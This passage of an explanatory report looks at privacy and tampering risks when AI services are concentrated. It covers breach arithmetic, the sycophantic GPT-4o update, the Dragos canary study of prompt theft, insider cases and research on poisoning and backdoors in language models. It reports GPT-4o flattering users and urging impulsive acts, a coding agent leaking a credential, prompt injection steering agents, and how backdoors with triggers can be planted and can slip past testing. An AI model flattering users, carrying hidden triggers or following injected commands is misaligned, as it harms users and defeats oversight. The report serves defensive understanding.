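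| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 1% | More than 99.99% |
| Standard deviation (how far a year typically strays from the average) | About 99 million | About 3 million |
| Chance that a year's breaches expose 100 million people or more | 1% | Less than 1 in 10⁶² |

In the country with small services, about ten services lose their data every year, and nearly everyone is unaffected. In the other country, nothing leaks in 99 years out of 100, on average, and everybody's conversations leak in the remaining year. At least 100 small services would have to fail in the same year to do even a tenth of that damage, which is practically impossible if they fail independently.

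That condition often does not hold. If the thousand services all send their customers' words to the same inference provider, or store them with the same cloud host, a breach at that supplier can expose all of them, much as a breach at one large service would.

One very large breach can do more harm than many small ones, even if the average number of people exposed is the same, because harm doesn't always rise in proportion to that number. The harm per person might fall in a very large breach, since a thief can only blackmail so many people. But a complete collection is worth more to some thieves than its parts. A foreign intelligence service with one small company's chats has a random sample of the population, while one with everybody's chats can look up a particular judge, and then the judge's family and colleagues. Banks, police and courts can also deal with ten modest breaches a year more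 easily than with one that affects the whole country at once.

The assumption that every service has the same chance of a breach fits outside hackers better than insiders. Suppose instead that each employee who can copy a service's entire store of conversations has the same small chance of doing so in a given year. The large service gives 50 people this access, and each small service gives it to 5. The large service is then about ten times as likely as any one small service to suffer an insider breach. Its expected loss is also ten times that of all the small services combined, even though they have 5,000 such employees, a hundred times as many. Concentration can therefore raise the average loss from insider threats as well as the chance of a catastrophe. The size of the increase depends on how many people can copy everything, and a large company can choose to keep that number low.

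### One model answering everyone

A change to a model or its instructions need not expose any data. Its reach, counted in conversations, is the product of four quantities:

reach = users × conversations per user per day × days until detection × share of conversations affected

The table shows how three kinds of tampering would affect a service with 1 billion users and a small competitor with 1 million, assuming each user has one conversation a day. All the numbers, including the detection times, are illustrative.

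| Change | Share of conversations affected | Days until detection | Reach with 1 billion users | Reach with 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crude edit that drags every answer to one topic | All | 0.5 | 500 million | 500,000 |
| A bias towards one brand of medicine when drugs come up | 1 in 100 | 30 | 300 million | 300,000 |
| A backdoor with a rare phrase as its trigger | 1 in 1 million | 730 | 730,000 | 730 |

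The more conversations a change affects, the sooner it tends to be detected. People soon notice a change that affects every answer, as they did with Grok in May 2025. The backdoor in this example lasts 1,460 times as long as the crude edit but still reaches far fewer conversations. The medicine bias comes much closer to the crude edit's reach because it affects a meaningful share of conversations and is plausible enough to go unnoticed for longer.

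Total harm is the number of affected conversations multiplied by the average harm in each. A backdoor that activates only when the model writes code for a government may therefore do more damage in 730 conversations than a clumsy slogan does in 500 million. Newer features are raising the average harm per affected conversation.

### What memory and personal agents add

Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* points out that when a ChatGPT user has turned on both memory and connected accounts, the service can combine data from those accounts with what the user shared earlier, and may save some of it in memory. If it saves a detail from an old email, deleting the email would not necessarily remove the saved copy.

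Personal agents can also act on what they find. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working when the user is away, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that a feature called Wallet lets ChatGPT users complete purchases. A breach of such an account could therefore expose a way into the user's other accounts as well as what the user wrote.

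Attackers outside the company can already try to misdirect agents through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in text that the agent will read. Fortune (2025) gives the examples of an agent that shares its user's emails or drains a bank account. A hidden command on a web page affects only the agents that read it, while an insider who altered the standing instructions for every agent could affect all of them.

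Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, and Wallet requires the user's approval for purchases. These approvals protect against outright theft, particularly if separate software enforces them so that the model cannot skip them. They offer less protection against biased advice. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. If somebody had tampered with the agent to favour one internet company, the user would see a saving, approve the switch and have no reason to complain.

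Fewer people have these agents than use the chatbots. OpenAI offers Dots only on paid plans, and ChatGPT had just over 100 million paying users in December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg. That is under a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly audience, but this smaller group could easily suffer more harm in total because their agents can access their mailboxes and shopping accounts. The reach formula also needs adjusting for agents, because one working in the background can take many actions without a conversation.

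### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One change has already reached a whole user base by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

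- On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished on Friday.
- Over the weekend staff watched early usage and user feedback. By Sunday they were sure that something was wrong.
- Late on Sunday night they edited the system prompt, which removed much of the effect.
- On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The first fix came about three days after the first users received the update, and complete removal took about five. OpenAI's account does not include a count of affected conversations. Even if each weekly user had only one conversation a week, ChatGPT would have handled about 70 million a day, or about 180 million between the end of the release on Friday and the prompt edit on Sunday night. Some of those used other models, and in many the user had said nothing that invited flattery, but many people use ChatGPT daily. The number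 of noticeably worse conversations could plausibly range from tens of millions to several hundred million.

OpenAI meant no harm when it combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal in post-training. The company believes that users' ratings tend to favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

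How the fault got through testing is more worrying than how long it lasted. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the test results were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

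So the trial users' ratings and habits counted in the fault's favour. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have produced the same result with more confidence. After the release, people described the problem in words, and VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Someone who wanted to get a bias past this kind of testing could try to make the model more pleasant at the same time. Unlike the GPT-4o team, they would also have a motive to keep the bias too subtle for users to complain about.

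### Whether size also protects users

The comparison of one large service with a thousand small ones used the same chance of a breach for all of them. This may be unfair to large companies, which can spread the cost of a good security team over far more customers. If this cuts the large service's yearly chance of a breach to 0.1% while the small ones stay at 1%, the average number of people exposed falls to 1 million a year, against 10 million for the small services. The large service is then much safer on average, but it still has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of exposing a billion people, which would almost never happen with the small ones.

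Attackers can also tell which companies hold the most valuable data. A foreign intelligence service that can recruit only one employee will get more from a company with a billion users than from one with a million, so the larger company's stronger defences have to withstand more capable attackers. The lapses at xAI and Anthropic show that well-funded companies can get basic controls wrong. They aren't evidence that small companies do better, because few reporters would cover the same lapse at a little-known firm.

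A second argument for size is that a billion users will spot a fault sooner than a million, though this doesn't reduce the number of conversations affected before the company acts on a report. If *q* is the chance that an affected conversation leads to such a report, an average of 1/*q* affected conversations will take place before the first one, regardless of the number of users. If *q* is 1 in 100,000, both services in the earlier example will have about 100,000 bad conversations before anyone raises the alarm about the crude edit. This will take about nine seconds on the large service and about two and a half hours on the small one.

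A service's size therefore makes no difference to the harm done before the fault is detected. After detection, a larger service does more harm because the fault continues until someone fixes it. If the repair takes half a day, the large service adds 500 million bad conversations and the small one adds 500,000.

The GPT-4o case suggests that even this is too favourable to large services, because OpenAI needed about three days, not seconds. A company with hundreds of millions of users constantly receives complaints of all kinds, and its staff must work out which ones point to a new fault. For a well-hidden backdoor, *q* may be close to zero, because the only person who sees the behaviour may be the accomplice who typed the trigger, or a victim who cannot tell that the answer is wrong. With *q* at 1 in 10 million and 1,000 affected conversations a day, the first useful report would take about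 27 years on average. The company would replace the model long before then, so the model's working life would limit the backdoor's reach, which would grow in direct proportion to the number of users.

Companies can look for attacks without waiting for complaints. When OpenAI described its plans to identify and block prompt-injection campaigns quickly, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed them because a centralised service can watch its entire user base for new patterns of attack. He expected a successful new attack to work only briefly, although it would still harm its first victims. A thousand small companies would each see only a fragment of the same campaign and might dismiss it as noise. But centralised monitoring usually depends on stored logs, which also increase what a single breach can expose.

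The third argument is that a repair reaches everyone too. OpenAI's prompt edit began to help users on the Sunday night without their having to do anything. A thousand separate services would each have had to notice the problem and make their own repair, and some would have taken months. For visible faults in a model's behaviour, this is the strongest argument in favour of size. But an update cannot retrieve leaked data. Restoring an earlier model does not undo a purchase either, and it may not correct what a tampered assistant has already saved in people's memories. The power to repair everyone's chatbot at once is also the power to damage it, so a company cannot give up one without the other and can only control who uses that power.

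Better records would settle much of this debate. For data breaches, the most useful records would be breach rates for services of different sizes under the same duty to report, including how many people were exposed and whether an insider was responsible. If large services exposed a much smaller fraction of their users per year over a long period, the argument that better security makes them safer would hold on average. But even a long record without breaches would be weak evidence about a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The number of people who can copy the whole data store is better evidence of that risk, and a company can count them today.

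To study changes to models, researchers would need to know when each incident began, was discovered and was repaired, what share of conversations it affected, and how the fault was discovered. Most of this information is available for the GPT-4o update, but that covers only one service and one conspicuous fault. To estimate how long unnoticed changes last, a company would have to plant harmless changes, some subtler than others, and measure how long its users and staff take to report them.

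## How user data leaks from AI services

Planting something harmless and waiting for a reaction also works for finding leaks. In 2026 the American security company Dragos put fake secrets into nearly two million prompts and watched for anyone using them. Its results are the best public evidence of what can happen to a prompt after it leaves the user's computer. They mostly concern leaks through suppliers, which are only one route by which conversations leave a service.

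| Route | Is an insider needed? | What usually leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or contractors read logs without a good reason | Yes | The accounts they look up |
| Criminals bribe support workers | Yes | The records those workers can open, often one customer at a time |
| Hackers break into a supplier | No, although a careless insider may give them a way in | Whatever the supplier stores or processes |
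| A reseller records traffic | Yes, the reseller, which has legitimate access to the requests it forwards | Every prompt and answer it handles |
| Somebody leaves storage open | Only a careless one, to make the mistake | Everything in the store |
| Thieves take over a user's account | No | That user's history, memories and connected accounts |

### The Dragos canary study

Moore (2026) reported the study for Dragos on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. It used canary tokens, unique fake secrets whose use reveals that someone has read the place where they were put. From July to November, the team sent prompts containing unique web links and login credentials to widely used AI services. Some of the credentials were keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded everything anyone did in them.

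Dragos found signs that attackers had broken into three inference providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). That breach may have gone unnoticed for as long as four months. The providers were also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those as well as the bait.

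The largest theft took place in late October. During a few short periods, Dragos had sent one provider about 200 AWS keys, each in a single request, and the attacker obtained every request from those periods. Because some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* notes that this has not been confirmed. If Dragos is right, the customer's privacy settings could not have protected those requests, because the theft happened before the settings took effect.

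At the other two providers, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers once a request is served. Such a flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," as Moore put it, because the attacker can copy prompts as they pass through, before the provider would store them.

The attackers tried some keys within hours. They searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add users so they could return later. Altogether, the keys were used in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, since secrets sent to both turned up on the same rented server.

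Other leaks happened without a break-in. One marketplace for AI services sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and some resellers were logging what customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to a server. The same machine tested several AWS keys, one of which had passed through a router, a service that forwards requests to other providers. The router was secretly sending some of its traffic to the marketplace, so customers who avoided the marketplace could still have their prompts end up there. The router's operator later told Dragos that it had stopped sending traffic there.

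Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The links were also opened when Dragos sent prompts to American companies that resell the lab's models, so the text was evidently reaching the lab. One large American provider also opened a secret link, and was still visiting it more than two months after a single request to its search service.

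Dragos did not name the lab, but on 24 November the Chinese AI company MiniMax published an explanation of similar behaviour, which the privacy site anoni.net summarises in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-data-retention ones, stored the links in logs and automatically opened some of them. It has since switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from its logs. It says that, apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

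One episode suggests that staff, as well as software, could access material stored from prompts at the lab Dragos studied. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, someone posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy. Dragos concludes that this was a copy of the full prompt, but a security log that kept only links would also explain the post. The people in the chat may have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint. In either case, the lab had kept at least part of the prompt.

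### What a stolen secret can prove

Each secret appeared in exactly one request, so Dragos could connect its use to a particular prompt, model, router and privacy setting. For example, suppose Dragos sends one fake key to provider A and a different one to provider B. If someone uses A's key, B cannot be the source. If both prompts had contained the same key, its use would have shown only that one of the two had leaked.

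This identifies a route, which may include several companies. A request can pass through a router and a reseller before it reaches the provider that runs the model, and each company can read the whole request. Comparing routes can narrow down the source. If keys sent to provider A leak no matter which router carries them, while keys sent to provider B through the same routers do not leak, provider A is the likely source.

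Dragos also mapped the routes. It put the address of an image on its own server into each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the error message from the next one, so the final message showed the chain of routers. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify, which would make a leak on those routes harder to attribute to a company.

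An attempt to log in with a planted key is stronger evidence of theft than an opened link, because it means that someone or their software took the key from a prompt and is trying to exploit it. A security scanner or search tool may open links automatically, so an opened link does not show theft. It does show that a system read the prompt and acted on it, which may break a privacy promise.

The method also misses anyone who reads stolen prompts without using the AWS keys in them, such as a spy searching for a politician's name or an employee reading a former partner's conversations. Three is therefore the minimum number of compromised providers among the services Dragos tested.

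The study also does not give a rate at which customers' data leaks. About 200 stolen keys out of nearly two million prompts is roughly 0.01%, but the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider at certain times, so this percentage depends on how many prompts Dragos happened to send there and when. Real customers spread their requests differently, so estimating how much of their data leaks would require a sample of providers weighted by the traffic they carry.

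Applying such a rate to the largest consumer services would be an even bigger mistake, because many of Dragos's findings involved routers or reseller marketplaces, and text typed into the ChatGPT app doesn't pass through either. The study doesn't show that these services leak at a similar rate, but it doesn't rule that out either, because its results would not reveal someone quietly stealing data at one of them.

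Dragos sells security products and services, so alarming findings are good for its business, and readers cannot check its claims about companies it has not named. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, sensibly concludes that a privacy flag binds only the first company to receive a prompt, but McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells tools that keep secrets out of prompts. OpenRouter, a large router, has the opposite interest because it gains nothing from admitting that its suppliers leak, so its response is more reassuring about the study's accuracy. It worked with the researchers and then removed three providers. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and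 caught 3 hacked providers*, notes that the researchers had flagged some of these endpoints and OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution.

OpenRouter said the study had shown no breach of its own systems. Neither company has said whether the three providers OpenRouter removed are the three Dragos found compromised. But OpenRouter's page links to notices from the providers Novita, Phala and Together AI. In its notice, Together AI explains how one leak happened.

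### Mistakes and break-ins at suppliers

On 21 November 2026 Together AI, an American inference provider, disclosed that an outsider had downloaded some of its customers' prompts. They were sent in June and July, according to the company's *Security event*. The company had collected the prompts, with authorisation, for software testing and stored them in a private online repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code.

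The samples came mainly from four days between 24 June and 14 July, and the customers had sent them to three different models. They included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The public disclosure came more than four months after the last of those days.

The agent was a careless insider, and the thief was an outsider who only had to find the credential. A limit on how long the company keeps ordinary logs might not have helped, because the leaked prompts were in a separate collection made for testing. Companies can easily overlook such copies when they describe where they keep customers' data.

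NEAR AI, another provider, had a more conventional break-in. According to its *Security Incident Report* (2026), an outsider exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that runs models on its servers. The intruder moved from one server to other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. On 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including some in the company's "confidential" mode. NEAR AI, which published its report the next day, found no sign that anyone had opened the conversations stored by its discontinued chat service, so the confirmed theft was small. It is harder to establish how many live requests the intruder saw, because watching them may leave little evidence.

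The same month, the inference provider Fireworks AI disclosed its second security incident. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reported that the incident had exposed customer data and some chats from Notion AI, the assistant built into the note-taking app Notion. Notion's customers may never have heard of Fireworks AI, even though it handled their chats. Notion could have had excellent control over its own staff and still not prevented the leak.

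These cases differ in how the intruder got in, but together they suggest that choosing trustworthy employees is not enough to protect conversations. Each supplier adds risk through its own staff, software and mistakes. A customer can ask a company which suppliers it uses, but Dragos's unidentified systems suggest that the company may not know all of them.

### Data that anyone could read

User data can be exposed without a break-in. An exposure at 302.ai, a platform that offers many companies' AI models through one account, involved 17.6 million files and more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody has confirmed that anyone accessed them maliciously, but this is only slightly reassuring, because a company that left storage open may not have kept records of who read it. The number of files exaggerates how many people could have been harmed, since one person can produce thousands of files and many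 files may contain nothing private.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet. Only 2% had a basic login barrier. An exposed endpoint does not necessarily hold anyone's conversations, and some of these may have been test machines or deliberately public services. The count is therefore a better measure of how often people set up AI software carelessly than of how much user data has leaked.

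Users can also make their own conversations public without realising it. Many chatbots let people share a conversation through a link, and anyone who finds the link may be able to read it. People who share a link with one colleague seldom expect strangers to collect it. Obsidian Security's *Incident Watch* describes how a researcher collected 143,000 shared conversations from several providers, some of which contained passwords or keys to other services. Because the links worked as designed, the companies had no break-in to detect.

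Training projects create more data to protect. In 2026 Meta paused a project over data it had collected from its own employees to train AI. Data collected from employees can include users' data. If a company records what a support worker types or sees while helping a customer, the recording may contain the customer's data as well. This would create a second copy of the conversation, which might be open to a research team that had no access to the original.

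### Stolen user accounts

Data can also leak from the user's computer. Malicious programs called infostealers search an infected machine for saved passwords and session tokens, the data that keeps a person signed in to a website. With a valid session token, a thief may be able to open the account without knowing the password or passing a second check. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* describes a market in which criminals sell stolen passwords and tokens for hijacking AI accounts.

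Many people who buy stolen AI accounts probably want to use the models at the owner's or the provider's expense, not to read the conversations. But whoever controls an account can usually read its history, and may be able to use any accounts connected to it.

Okta, which sells login software, reports that some AI companies detect this abuse, sign the affected users out and remove their stored payment cards. This limits the financial damage, but it cannot retrieve conversations the thief has already copied. The company's systems may be unable to distinguish the theft from the real user reading old chats.

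Each stolen account normally exposes only one person, far fewer than an open database can expose at once, but the losses can add up. For example, if thieves took over a hypothetical one in 1,000 ChatGPT accounts over a year, they would affect 1.2 million people, with no single incident large enough to attract attention. A list of famous breaches may therefore understate this kind of harm.

### Deliberate theft by staff

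The best-documented cases of employees stealing users' data from a mass service come from outside AI. In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up the email addresses, phone numbers and other private details of accounts that criticised the Saudi government, in return for a luxury watch and at least $200,000. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

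US prosecutors accused a second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, of accessing the private data of more than 6,000 accounts over about six months in 2015. Twitter put Alzabarah on leave that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, so he has not stood trial. The charges became public only in November 2019.

The breach involved 6,000 accounts, or 0.002% of Twitter's roughly 300 million monthly users at the time. But a foreign government wanted to identify some of its anonymous critics, and the breach put those people and their relatives in grave danger. An insider can search for the few records that matter most to a client, while a hacker who briefly controls one server gets only the data that passes through it.

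In a larger and more commercial case, criminals bribed overseas support agents at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customers' names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. The criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. According to the company's filings, the theft began in late December 2024 and affected 69,461 people, fewer than 1% of the customers who made transactions each month.

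In the months before it learned of the wider campaign, Coinbase had noticed individual agents opening records without a business reason and fired them. It said it discovered the campaign on 11 May 2025, when the criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused to pay and estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

About 136 days passed between the start of the theft and the demand, so the support agents copied the details of about 500 customers a day on average. That is slower than copying a whole database, but fast enough to do a great deal of harm. They needed no technical skill, and the bribes cost the criminals far less than the theft cost Coinbase.

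Both precedents apply fairly well to AI services, which also employ support staff and engineers who can open users' records. Those records may be more sensitive. Twitter's insiders mostly obtained details that identified people, while a chatbot's logs may describe a user's affair, debt or illness, which a blackmailer could use directly. But a bribed agent at an AI company usually cannot help a criminal empty a customer's account, so ordinary thieves may find the data harder to turn into money. The greater risk may come from buyers who want information about particular people.

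### Whether malicious insiders are the main danger

Documented leaks of user data from AI services come mainly from hacked suppliers, exposed credentials, unsecured storage and companies that handle prompts in ways their customers don't expect. None of the AI incidents described here involved an employee who deliberately stole users' conversations from a large consumer service. Judged by the number of known incidents, the public record does not show that malicious employees are the main danger to user data.

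The disagreement is partly about who counts as an insider. Vendors should count when they hold the same customer data, and by that definition the AI record does include malicious insiders. Marketplace resellers had legitimate access to customers' prompts, and at least one tried to use passwords it found in them. The leak at Together AI also began with an insider, but that insider was software and the leak was unintentional. A company that divides its security budget between "insiders" and "suppliers" could overlook a supplier's insiders.

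The record is also biased towards leaks that outsiders can find, which would make malicious insiders look rarer than they are. A researcher can scan the internet for open storage or plant fake keys in prompts without anyone's permission, but only the company can see that an employee has opened a stranger's chat history. Twitter's case took four years to come out, and Coinbase disclosed the full extent of its problem after criminals threatened to reveal it.

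The big AI services also have not existed long enough for a clean record to mean much. Suppose five of them have each run for three years without an insider copying the whole store of conversations. If the yearly chance of such a theft at each service is *p*, the chance of seeing none in those 15 service-years is (1 − *p*)¹⁵, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 18%. A clean record of this length therefore cannot rule out even a fairly high risk. The calculation also assumes that every theft would have become public, and the record is weaker evidence if some could have stayed secret.

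The main danger also depends on who is using AI and how. For a business that sends prompts through a router to whichever provider is cheapest, suppliers are the more pressing worry, given Dragos's findings. Someone who uses a large company's own app depends on fewer suppliers, so the company's staff and the security of the user's own account matter more. A dissident or a judge could be harmed more by one bribed employee than by a leak of 17 million files that nobody reads.

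## Data poisoning and how little of it is needed

Data poisoning puts harmful text into the training data of an AI service's models. The danger depends largely on how much poisoned text it takes to change a model's behaviour. Since 2025, researchers have found that simple changes in behaviour take very little poisoned text, and that the amount hardly grows with the size of the model.

### How poisoned examples change a model

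Training adjusts a model's weights to better predict the training text, regardless of who wrote it or why. Suppose a few hundred documents contain a made-up word that is always followed by nonsense. Linking the word to nonsense helps the model predict these documents, so training creates that link. The rest of the training text does little to weaken the link because it never contains the word.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, separate data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training procedure itself. At a company that trains its own models, model poisoning is an attack for insiders, or for outsiders who have broken in. Data poisoning is open to many more people, who may have one of three aims:

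- Degrading the model, so that it performs worse at everything.
- Biasing it in general, so that it favours a party, country or product in every relevant conversation.
- Planting a backdoor, so that it misbehaves only when the trigger is present.

Degrading a model takes the most poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupt. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

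Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the model responded smoothly to the poison, a would generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured values of a were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because language models learn a good deal from rare examples. Both constants also changed with model size and training length, so the amount of poison needed to ruin a model varies. But the damage depends on the poisoned share, and even a small share of trillions of tokens is a huge amount of text. Ordinary performance tests would also tend to reveal the damage.

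Less poison can create a general bias, but the bias seems to wear off. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the chosen company. For the largest model, the figure was 52.5% without poison, 63.7% when 0.001% of the training text (about 520,000 tokens) was poisoned, and 71.5% when 0.1% was poisoned.

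Ordinary post-training then removed most of this bias. The same model ended at about 54% with either amount of poison, against 51.3% for a clean model. The smallest model kept about 40% of its bias, and the two largest kept less than 15%. This is encouraging, although the test covered only three pairs of rivals and used models far smaller than those behind popular chatbots. Post-training may work well here because it reshapes ordinary answers, which is where a general bias appears, whereas a backdoor stays inactive during post-training unless its trigger comes up.

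### From a percentage to a number of documents

Early research often assumed that an attacker could get poison into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested this assumption on ten datasets that listed the web addresses of images without storing the images. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and supply different images to whoever downloaded the dataset next. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten datasets, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

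Carlini and colleagues also found that Wikipedia's snapshots, the copies that many developers train on, followed a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before a snapshot would remain in it even if volunteers corrected the live page minutes later. At the time, the team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. After the team's warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks, which show whether a file has changed since it was added to the dataset's list.

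Like most work of that period, this study measured the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data. That measure made large language models look fairly safe, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more of it to reach the same percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage was the right measure.

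The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

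The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, where a rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

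The poisoned share for the largest model was tiny. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000:

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The poisoned text made up about one in every 620,000 training tokens. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training text, which for this model would have been 260 million tokens, about 600 times as much.

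Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on the share.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The team also taught the language switch to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether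 the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

These experiments have important limits. The behaviours were simple, the largest model had 13 billion parameters, and none of the models went through full commercial post-training. In one follow-up test, the team trained backdoored models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar exercise brought Pythia's almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A company's safety training could accidentally counter a backdoor that made its model answer harmful requests, because it teaches the model to refuse them. The company would be much less likely to counter a behaviour it had not thought of.

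The main objection, from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), is that making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it steal data, and that 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading models. The 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible, but it doesn't prove that so few documents could install a complicated backdoor in a leading model.

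### Harder behaviours and larger models

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a team working mostly at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, has since tested a more harmful behaviour. The team trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Clean post-training then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and, in the other, a company's name in a file path, which occurs naturally on the target's machines.

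| Parameters | Success with the natural trigger | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because they count every prompt for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. Without the trigger, at most 0.06% of responses contained the command. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

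This answers part of the objection to Souly and colleagues' work, since a harmful action survived a full, realistic training process, but it does not confirm that 250 documents are enough to produce such an action. A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, which held roughly as much text as the 250 longer ones in the earlier study, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. They ran that test once, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so both figures are rough. They did not try the more effective natural trigger at these low doses. A few hundred documents are enough to produce a simple behaviour measured straight after pre-training, but nobody has yet shown how few would make a finished agent reliably take a harmful action.

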